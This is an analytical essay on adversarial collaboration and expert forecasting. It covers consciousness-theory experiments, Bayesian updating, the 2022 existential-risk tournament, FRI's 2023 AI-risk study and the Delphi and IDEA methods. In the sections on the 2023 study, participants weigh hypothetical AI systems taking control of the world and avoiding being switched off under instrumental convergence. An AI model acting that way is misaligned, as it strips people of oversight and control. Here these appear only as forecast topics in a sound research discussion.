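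Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this last idea in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. The test uses an illusion in which a stationary target seems to vanish when a pattern moves around it. In one condition, people then look toward where the target was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while a computer moves the display to reproduce the earlier eye movement, so that the eye receives the same input both times. If active inference drives changes in experience, the target should reappear sooner when people move their eyes. According to the protocol, finding no difference would be strong evidence against the theory.

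The other two theories predict much less about this experiment. Their proponents accept that action can influence what people see, but neither theory requires it. To make a prediction, they need auxiliary assumptions about how movement and attention affect perception, and they are less confident in that prediction. Robinson and colleagues regard this as a drawback of making very different theories share an experiment. Researchers who look for a test on which every side has a prediction can also end up with one that matters little to any side.

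INTREPID runs several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and has the proponents of all three theories register a prediction and a level of confidence for each experiment. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, for instance, describes an experiment that mostly tests IIT. Robinson and colleagues, who were still collecting data in December 2025, ask readers not to judge the outcome until all the results are in.

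Active inference needs an auxiliary assumption even in its own experiment. The researchers can only reduce active inference, because stopping it completely would make a person unconscious, so they have to assume that people who keep their eyes still do much less of it. But people can shift their attention without moving their eyes. If the target reappears equally soon in both conditions, Friston's side could say that the passive viewers were attending to the right place all along. The researchers plan to measure pupil size and tiny eye movements, which should make that claim easier to check.

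The same logic applies to Cogitate. A theory and an auxiliary assumption together imply a result. If the result fails to appear, at least one of them is false, but the experiment alone does not show which. People who have spent decades on a theory will usually blame the assumption, sometimes correctly.

### Calculating how far to move

Ferrante and colleagues wrote that the field urgently needs a formal way to combine results of unequal importance. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston had proposed one in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (2023). Their method uses each experiment to update beliefs by Bayes' rule and scores the theories on a common scale of evidence. The scores accumulate, so a study can be useful without being decisive.

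Before the data arrive, each side records its credence, the probability it gives to a theory being true. It also records how probable each theory makes each possible result. For two rival theories, A and B, Bayes' rule then gives

odds on A after the result = odds on A before × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true).

Suppose that either active inference or a rival theory must be true, but not both. Both sides agree on the chance that the target will reappear sooner with eye movement, which in this invented example is 90% if active inference is true and 40% if the rival is. A proponent starts out 80% confident in active inference, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the target does reappear sooner, the odds become 4 × 0.9/0.4 = 9 to 1, or 90%. If it does not, they become 4 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.67 to 1, or 40%. By the same calculation, a critic who starts at 20% would move to 36% or 4%.

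| Credence in A | Before | Target reappears sooner | It does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Critic | 20% | 36% | 4% |

Both people change their views in the same direction but still disagree afterwards. Success narrows the gap between them only from 60 percentage points to 54, while failure narrows it to 36. Failure lowers the proponent's confidence more than success raises it, because the proponent already expected success. Two people can therefore still disagree after one experiment without either being stubborn, provided each has changed their view as much as their own probabilities imply.

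The prediction also depends on the auxiliary assumption that keeping the eyes still reduces active inference. Suppose everyone is only 60% sure of this assumption if A is true. If it is false, A predicts the same 40% chance of an earlier reappearance as B. The overall chance under A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. If the target fails to reappear sooner, the proponent's odds on A fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.6 = 2, and their credence falls from 80% to 67% instead of to 40%. Confidence in the assumption falls further. Given that A is true, its probability drops from 60% to (0.6 × 0.1)/0.3 = 20%.

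So it can be reasonable to keep a theory after a failed prediction and blame the set-up, if the doubts about the set-up existed beforehand. Registering those doubts also reduces the credit for success: the proponent's confidence in the theory would have risen only to 87.5%, not 90%. A proponent who registers the confident 90% prediction and discovers the problem afterwards gets full credit for a success but only part of the blame for a failure. Registering the numbers lets others see this, but it cannot force anyone to accept the result of the calculation.

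The method shows only which of two theories predicted the results better. One can do much better than the other even if both are false, which matters in consciousness science because the field has so many theories. The two sides must also agree on how probable each theory makes each result, which is difficult when a theory's proponents are still working out what it implies.

In Cogitate, the proponents agreed on what would count as a pass or a failure, but the published results do not include a calculation of how much each failure should have changed their confidence in their theories. IIT's supporters could have said in advance how much they would trust a negative result from only a dozen electrodes in the early visual areas, even though they could not have known exactly where surgeons would place them.

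## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about events that nobody could stage, so its organisers had to rely on argument, whereas the consciousness researchers could run an experiment. The idea dates from the summer of 2021, when Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for a grant. Many people were then citing the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates of the risks to humanity, which he had listed in a table in his recent book *The Precipice*. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people believed about these risks.

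Three months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on forecasts of existential risk comes slowly and that good early indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find. An ordinary forecasting contest would not have suited the subject, so the tournament paid for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

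### Participants and questions

About 500 people applied and 169 took part, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI's series of posts on the findings, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the question on extinction from AI.

Only some of the 80 or so experts worked on AI. The others specialised in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. FRI recruited more AI experts than climate experts because it had more questions about AI, and it had only about ten nuclear experts. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, reports in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that 27 AI experts and 44 other experts answered the question on extinction from AI. Another published count is 29 AI experts. By either count, the tournament's most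 quoted expert forecast is the median of fewer than 30 answers.

Karger calls the participants a convenience sample. He contacted superforecasters personally, and three told him they did not want to forecast these risks because they thought the experts were wrong. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts preferred to spend the 50 hours reducing the risks instead of forecasting them. Both kinds of refusal would have made the two groups look more alike than they are. The large share of experts with ties to effective altruism probably made the groups look more different.

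The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers spent roughly six months defining the terms used in them. Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI benchmarks and spending, and could answer more.

### The four stages

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
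2. They joined an online team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams, and its members could revise theirs once more. Teams also wrote wikis summarising their reasoning for the others to read.

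At every stage, participants recorded a probability and a written rationale. Teammates voted on which comments and explanations were most useful, and FRI paid the winners. FRI also promised bonuses for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For more distant questions, it rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast. Participants had written more than five million words by the time forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

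The order of the stages was a good choice. Superforecasters had no expert teammates in the second stage, so they could not have been responding to one if they changed their forecasts then. A change in the third stage could have come from the experts or from the news.

### What the groups forecast about AI

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
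| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes other than humans | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those fields, while the figures for any cause come from all the experts. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse these figures. Karger himself, at one point in his interview, gives 6% and 1% as the final forecasts for AI, though these are for extinction from all causes.

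The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. Even the superforecasters expected great progress within about 40 years.

AI experts and superforecasters differed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this difference helps explain their disagreement about risk. Someone who expects very capable machines can also expect businesses to adopt them gradually and governments to regulate them, which would make both explosive growth and disaster unlikely.

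FRI's analysts found a similar division when they summarised the written arguments. Participants who worried about AI expected rapid progress to continue, doubted that researchers would manage to align AI systems with human values, and thought people would keep using them anyway. The others expected regulation or a shortage of data to slow progress, were more hopeful about alignment, and thought people would refuse to use systems they knew to be dangerous. Some also argued that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places.

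Even so, the groups had similar priorities. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave the largest share to AI. A person who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% can still think the world spends too little on preventing it.

### Nuclear and biological risks

FRI's finding that specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. As a ratio, their disagreement about extinction was almost as large for nuclear war as for AI. Specialists seem to have been several times as worried as superforecasters about whichever danger they studied, and AI stands out mainly because both groups considered it the most likely cause of extinction.

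The experts and forecasters did agree about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts were not simply pessimists or bad at handling small probabilities. For an asteroid impact, both groups could start from a long record of past impacts. No such record exists for a war between humans and machines, so each participant had to decide what to compare it with.

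The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. In *The Precipice*, Ord had guessed that engineered pandemics were about 30 times as great an existential threat as nuclear war. His estimates include disasters that some people survive, but that does not obviously explain the reversed order. The reversal suggests that the superforecasters did not just scale down estimates they had read.

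These differences matter to anyone who uses the forecasts. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it will help someone cause a biological catastrophe. He calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating that chance, but warns that they may be wrong. Many of his results depend on whether he uses the experts' figure or the superforecasters'. Karger advises trying both and being less confident in the answer if it changes.

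People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. They may have thought that the world is fragile, so that the same weak institutions would fail in a pandemic or an AI crisis. Or they may have been more pessimistic by temperament. Karger says the data don't show which explanation is right. Either would make the dispute about AI harder to resolve with facts about AI alone.

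### How far the forecasts moved

In the private first stage, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap between them had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio had fallen from 12 to about 8.

The two groups' forecasts moved more than one would expect from Karger and colleagues, who concluded that neither side had materially moved the other. Still, this is poor evidence that the groups learned from each other. The superforecasters became slightly less worried, which by itself would have widened the gap, and it narrowed only because the experts' median fell faster. McCluskey notes that the specialists in existential risk generally, who belonged to neither group, showed no clear pattern.

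Karger does not put much weight on the convergence either. It was statistically significant at the 5% level only if the forecasts were assumed to be independent, and after months of discussion they no longer were. He adds that news during the tournament may have reassured the experts, because AI safety was attracting more attention. He saw some convergence on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but too few people had answered the shorter-term questions both early and late for a proper comparison.

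One of those shorter-run questions, on the cost of the most expensive AI training run, suggests that agreement is not always progress. According to McCluskey, the AI experts began with a forecast of $10 billion for 2030 and ended at $180 million, close to the superforecasters. By mid-2023 he cited an estimate that Anthropic would spend up to $150 million on its next model alone. Discussion seems to have moved the experts away from a better forecast. Very few experts may have been involved, since a similar question about computing power attracted only two.

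Forecasters can also change their minds without moving the median. McCluskey first put extinction from non-human causes at 0.01%, then raised his forecast to 2% after a teammate asked whether an alien invasion would count and the organisers said it would. An expert who replied to his account remembered persuading "quite a few people" to take the risks more seriously, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. But these successes were too few to affect the overall results, or were offset by movement the other way.

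Most of the useful discussion in McCluskey's team came early. He thought the first round of persuasion had been moderately productive, but a couple of weeks would have been enough for almost all of it. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. He read the other teams' wikis near the end and rarely found an important point his own team had missed. Another participant, however, found the later discussions the best.

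### Criticisms of the tournament

McCluskey saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the experts knew more than journalists or politicians, but that he knew as much about AI risk as any of them he met. If he is right, the tournament compared skilled forecasters with people who had published something respectable on a related subject, and its results are weak evidence of what the leading AI researchers would have forecast. A participant on the other side of the debate similarly complained that the people who worried about AI had only a superficial grasp of machine learning.

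McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, and FRI did recruit from universities, industry and think tanks. Karger points out that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys, so an unusual choice of experts probably does not explain why their figures were high. It could explain why they failed to persuade anyone, since a sceptic has little reason to defer to a specialist who cannot answer a technical question about how AI systems work.

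The number of questions made it difficult to discuss any of them in depth. McCluskey wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers asked everyone to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He had to search many pages of a complicated website for new comments, and some people's forecasts stayed invisible because they were entered in the wrong order.

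Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had similar complaints. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited over a week for a reply, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. His teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and he thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another wanted calls, because he could not remember ever changing his mind in a written comment thread.

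Karger accepts much of this criticism. Participants did not have to join video calls, and no moderator noticed when two people were stuck and helped them find out why. He also calls the shortage of early answers to the shorter-run questions a flaw. FRI's 2023 follow-up study covered only AI and gave participants far more guidance, so it was a fairer test of whether a better format would help.

A reader of the full report found that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. McCluskey suspects that being outnumbered put mild pressure on the remaining experts to conform, and that superforecasters were more persuasive anyway because they had more practice turning general knowledge into probabilities. This would fit the AI forecasts, where the experts did most of the shifting. But the experts who left may also have differed from those who stayed.

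Some of those who remained made little effort. One participant remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible if the later period includes the earlier one. But low effort cannot fully explain the lack of agreement, because FRI found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds.

A more fundamental objection is that people may not know what they mean by a small probability. FRI surveyed members of the public, whose median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the experts' median and the forecasters'. When FRI showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. In a later test without the lowest of these examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so they may have meant only that the risk was very small.

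An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but FRI had not tested either group. Even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be a factor of 600, much larger than the eightfold gap between the groups. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the finding that experts gave higher ones, although a difference in how the groups use small numbers could explain part of that gap too.

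McCluskey thinks the failure to persuade was partly his fault. Many superforecasters thought that claims about recent progress in AI were the latest in a long series of exaggerations, and he had spent so much time among people who took the progress seriously that he had no answer ready. His main success was with a man who doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to think that the problem might be solvable. The man probably had other doubts that he never described.

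This criticism has since gained some support. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the resolved questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. A better account of the technology in 2022 might have corrected some of that error, but it might have changed the extinction forecasts less, because the superforecasters already expected advanced AI by 2060 and still thought it would almost certainly not kill everyone. McCluskey himself guesses that disagreement about how powerful AI will become this century explains only about half of the dispute.

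## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI gave 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants eight weeks to argue about a single question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Unlike in the 2022 tournament, it paired them for video calls and had moderators keep the discussion going. By the end, the skeptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

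Rosenberg and colleagues concluded in their March 2024 report that neither side substantially updated toward the other. They also listed all 22 participants' first and last forecasts, with any reasons given for a change. Much of the movement in these forecasts had little to do with the other side's arguments.

### Participants and procedure

FRI picked 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed FRI's researchers or fellow participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. They had already had months to consider the arguments about AI risk, and anyone who had been persuaded to go above 1% would not have qualified, so FRI had in effect selected people who were hard to persuade.

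FRI wanted people for the concerned group who were likely to give a figure above 10% and could explain their views clearly. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, including people at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of them had strong public records of short-run forecasting.

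Some members of the two camps began with closer forecasts than the medians suggest. Two skeptics began above 1%, at 1.5% and 3%, and three concerned participants began at 10% or lower. The lowest forecast among the concerned participants was 4%, one percentage point above the highest among the skeptics.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had more to do, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written explanations.

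As extra preparation, FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe a matching program of skeptical reading and speakers for the concerned group. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for worry could persuade skeptics than of whether skeptical arguments could persuade the concerned group.

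Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs spoke without a moderator. At that rate, nobody would have spoken to more than about four of their 11 opponents, so most of the discussion between the camps was on an online forum. Moderators started threads there on the main points of disagreement and intervened a few times when an exchange became combative. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

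### First and last forecasts

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| First median | 0.10% | 25% |
| Last median | 0.12% | 20% |
| First mean | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Last mean | 0.46% | 23.4% |
| First range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Last range | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their forecast | 5, plus 1 correcting a typo | 0 |
| Lowered it | 4 | 6 |
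| Left it unchanged | 1 | 5 |

The concerned group's final mean is the average of the 11 individual forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues give 23.8% in their summary table, which differs slightly from the average of the forecasts they list.

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it is unclear which way the group moved. The mean fell mainly because the two most worried skeptics became less worried. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth-highest, and in each camp one person's revision changed it. The concerned group's median would have stayed at 25% if one participant had not gone down from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median would have stayed at 0.10% if one person had not gone up to 0.12%.

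### Percentage points and log odds

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, or by about 20%. Nearly all of that change came from the concerned group. The skeptics' median started at 0.1%, so even a tenfold increase to 1% would have closed the gap by less than one point.

Log odds treat small probabilities differently. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Taking the natural logarithm gives

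log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log odds. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log odds, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large on this scale as one from 20% to 33%.

| Log odds of the median forecast | First | Last | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | −1.10 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Skeptics | −6.91 | −6.72 | +0.18 |
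| Gap | 5.81 | 5.34 | −0.47 |

On this scale, the gap narrowed by only about 8%, and the skeptics account for nearly two-fifths of the narrowing.

Percentage points are the better scale for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the expected harm is proportional to the probability. Log odds are better for measuring persuasion. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds the same amount to the log odds wherever a person starts. The median skeptic's change is what one would expect from evidence 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The median concerned participant's change corresponds to evidence about 1.3 times as likely in the safer world. Both are very weak evidence for eight weeks' work.

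The choice of scale affects another of the study's comparisons. FRI also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the skeptical group. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe. They are closer in log odds, with a gap of 3.8, but further apart in percentage points, with a gap of 31. The gap is large on either scale, so the camps disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

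But log odds give great weight to tiny numbers that people may not have thought about carefully. One skeptic's first forecast is recorded as 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. The skeptic later said that the entry was a typo and should have been one in a million, but gave the original entry as one in ten million, which doesn't match the record. If FRI had averaged the skeptics' log odds instead of taking their median, correcting this one entry would have raised the average by 0.63, more than the total narrowing of the gap between the two camps.

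### Why individual forecasts changed

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because society was responding to AI risk better than they had expected. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just become available, and regulators and the public were starting to react. One participant dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing or stopping AI research had begun to look more feasible, citing a change in public opinion and a statement on AI risk by leading figures in the field. Another dropped from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

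The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation in the United States and the European Union. The discussions may have prompted that, so all three might not have made the same changes if they had only followed the news on their own. But together they account for 38 of the 55 percentage points that the group's forecasts fell in total, and 30 of those came from one person. Without their changes, the median would have stayed at 25%.

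The same group had often answered conditional questions by saying that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. Yet a few weeks of political attention, with few policies in place, was enough to change three of them. People may be poor judges of what will change their minds, which would be a problem for a method that relies on asking them.

Only one concerned participant explicitly credited the study's own discussions with changing their forecast. This person, the most worried of the 22, went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to the possibility that AI might take control of the world without making humans extinct, at least for a long time. FRI's definition of existential catastrophe does not cover such a takeover, which the participant now gave a 10% chance. The lower forecast therefore does not mean that they expected AI to be safer.

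Of the other two, one lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of extinctions caused by early humans was less bleak than they had assumed. The other, the least worried member of the group, went from 4% to 2.4% without giving a reason.

The skeptics changed their forecasts more often, but in both directions and for more varied reasons. The largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%, by a participant who had come to worry that conflict might break out while AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior. Another participant went from 0.1% to 0.2% after learning more about how developers such as Geoffrey Hinton saw the danger and noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed later. This participant briefly went as high as 0.3%, then came down after preparing for a call and working out how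 extreme the economic collapse in the definition would have to be.

Another skeptic became more worried after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. After the project formally ended, this person became less worried again because they expected regulation and greater secrecy to slow progress. They finished at 2%, down from 3%. FRI captured the second change in this person's view because it kept recording after the end of May.

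One participant began with a forecast of 0.000001%. During a call, they wondered how likely they were to change it in the next seven years. They thought the chance was about 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They realised this meant their forecast was already too low, so they raised it tenfold. They later raised it again, with "very little in the way of logic", to 0.0001%. The final forecast was 100 times the first, but the increase was less than 0.0001 percentage points.

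### Agreement about the longer term

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed everyone about a wider range of outcomes. Both camps thought "powerful AI" would probably exist by 2100. The skeptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, to be judged by a panel of economists.

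They also gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would do severe harm within 1,000 years. FRI defined severe harm as extinction, a fall in population of more than half, or typical human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale, whether the cause was an AI system or people misusing one.

| Median chance of severe harm from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
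| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group expected that if AI did great harm, it would probably do so this century. The skeptics spread their probability across the whole period. Their figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because FRI calculated the median for each period separately.

This agreement is weaker than it appears. At least three-quarters of the concerned group gave humanity a lower chance of escaping severe harm than the median skeptic did. FRI also asked about the longer periods only for all the harms combined, so a skeptic who expected widespread misery in 2600 and a concerned participant who expected extinction in 2050 could have given the same probability. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was 0.02%.

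The survey found that many skeptics considered their own estimates of AI risk alarmingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The concerned participants expected AI to transform life this century, for better or worse, and the skeptics mostly did not. The concerned group's median probability of a very good outcome by 2100, with powerful AI in use and typical well-being above 8 out of 10, was 38%, compared with 13.5% for the skeptics. The skeptics gave higher probabilities to middling well-being (25.5%, against 10% for the concerned group) and to powerful AI that exists but is not widely used (20.4%, against 4%). The median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43% for the concerned group and 2% for the skeptics, and the highest skeptical forecast was below the lowest concerned one.

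FRI asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. This question produced the widest disagreement about timing. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

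FRI held follow-up calls with three skeptics to find out why they expected AI to outperform people at almost all mental work by 2100 but people to remain in charge for another 350 years. They argued that the last 5% of tasks could include many important ones, just as self-driving cars had struggled with rare situations. They also argued that physical skills, which an AI would need to control resources in the real world, might take much longer than mental ones. Training data might run out, and societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely or find it too expensive.

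These arguments explain how there could be a delay, but not why it would last for centuries. Very capable AI might help to overcome each obstacle, and the concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development. The figure of 2450 probably means a date beyond any period the forecaster could usefully think about. A skeptic said in one call that their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, although the camps' different forecasts of deliberate extinction suggest that they also disagreed about what powerful AI would do.

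### Limits of the design

The study had no control group to separate the effect of discussion from that of the news. All six concerned participants who changed their forecasts lowered them. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, there would have been a 1 in 32 chance of all six moving in the same direction. But they all lived through the same political events, so the pattern does not show that the skeptics persuaded them.

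A control group would matter less for the finding that the camps remained far apart, because a large gap was still there in May, whatever effect the news had. In principle, alarming news could have hidden the effect of reassuring arguments, or the other way round, but the two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly to leave the skeptics' median where it was.

Each group had only 11 people, so one person changing their forecast could move the median, and this happened in both groups. Forecasts also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The concerned group's final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and the highest skeptical forecast was 20,000 times the lowest. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they were measuring many different views about AI risk rather than just two.

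FRI recruited people for their disagreement, so the results are weak evidence of how someone less committed would respond to the same arguments. A researcher who put the risk at 3% and had never thought about it for long might have changed their estimate much more. The concerned participants were also good advocates for their position, which helped others understand it but may have made them harder to persuade.

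The uneven hours are a smaller problem. The skeptics spent more time, but their median forecast changed less in log odds than the concerned group's, the opposite of what we would expect if time spent were what mattered. The study does provide less evidence about how the concerned group would respond to long engagement with skeptical arguments. That group's median member spent 31 hours over eight weeks, or about four hours a week, on everything, including forecasts and calls.

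Open Philanthropy's role is another reason for some caution. It paid for the study, recommended many of the participants and much of the reading, and provided one of the outside experts. A panel of its researchers would also judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. To limit bias, FRI specified that half of the panel would work on long-run risks and half on global health. Any influence would presumably have favoured greater concern about AI, but most of the forecasts did not move in that direction.

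In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the study as moderate evidence that poor engagement and misunderstanding do not explain the dispute, but in their conclusion they call the evidence strong. "Moderate" is easier to defend because the study had no comparison group.

The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its title refers to changes in belief, which is a narrower subject than the roots of disagreement in the 2024 report's title. Changes in belief are also what forecasts made before and after discussion measure most directly. Peer review can improve the analysis and the wording of the conclusions, but the exercise had ended in May 2023, so it was too late to add participants or a control group.

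## Running the rounds and rewarding the participants

In the 2023 study, all 22 participants worked under the same rules, so nobody can tell whether the moderated calls or the summaries of opposing views made a difference. Researchers who study expert judgement have tested some of these choices separately, mostly on questions whose answers could be checked within months. They have also tested Delphi and IDEA, two complete procedures that combine many of the same steps.

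### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a committee without the social pressure and dominant members. Rowe and Wright (2001) describe the classical version in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*.

1. A facilitator asks the panellists which issues matter and turns their replies into a questionnaire.
2. Each panellist answers privately with numbers.
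3. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. Panellists outside that range may have to give their reasons, anonymously.
4. Everyone revises privately. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, usually by the third round of estimates.
5. The mean or median of the last round becomes the panel's forecast.

Rowe and Wright counted the studies that had compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi was more accurate than an ordinary meeting in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in one. Compared with the simple average of estimates from people who never interacted, it was more accurate in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. These counts don't measure the size of the difference, but Rowe and Wright describe Delphi as only "somewhat" more accurate than simple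 averages. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

Many of the participants were students answering questions they knew little about, such as the diameter of Jupiter. In one experiment with professionals, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields but less accurate on others. This suggests that forecasters on a hybrid panel who know little about AI might follow the group's median in the wrong direction.

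Extra rounds don't reliably improve accuracy. One team of researchers found that accuracy rose until the fourth round, while another found that it peaked at the third and then fell. Rowe and Wright advise against adding rounds to force a consensus if panellists have fundamental reasons for disagreeing.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates but gives more time to questioning other people's evidence. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with 76 people and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find on one reef.

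1. Investigate: over two weeks, each person researched the questions and privately gave a best estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. The facilitator then rescaled every range to 80% confidence. Someone with a best estimate of 20 who was 60% sure of a range from 10 to 30 would get a range of 20 ± 10 × 80/60, or about 7 to 33.
2. Discuss: the facilitator divided people at random into eight groups and showed each group its members' anonymous answers. For ten days, members sent in comments, which the facilitator compiled and emailed round.
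3. Estimate: everyone gave a second private answer.
4. Aggregate: the researchers averaged the answers within each group.

Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The median group's error fell about 13%, from 0.031 to 0.027, on a scale where the worst possible error on a question is 0.31. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% of the time after it. Simple averaging helped more than discussion did, since the median group's error was already about a quarter lower than the median individual's before anyone had talked.

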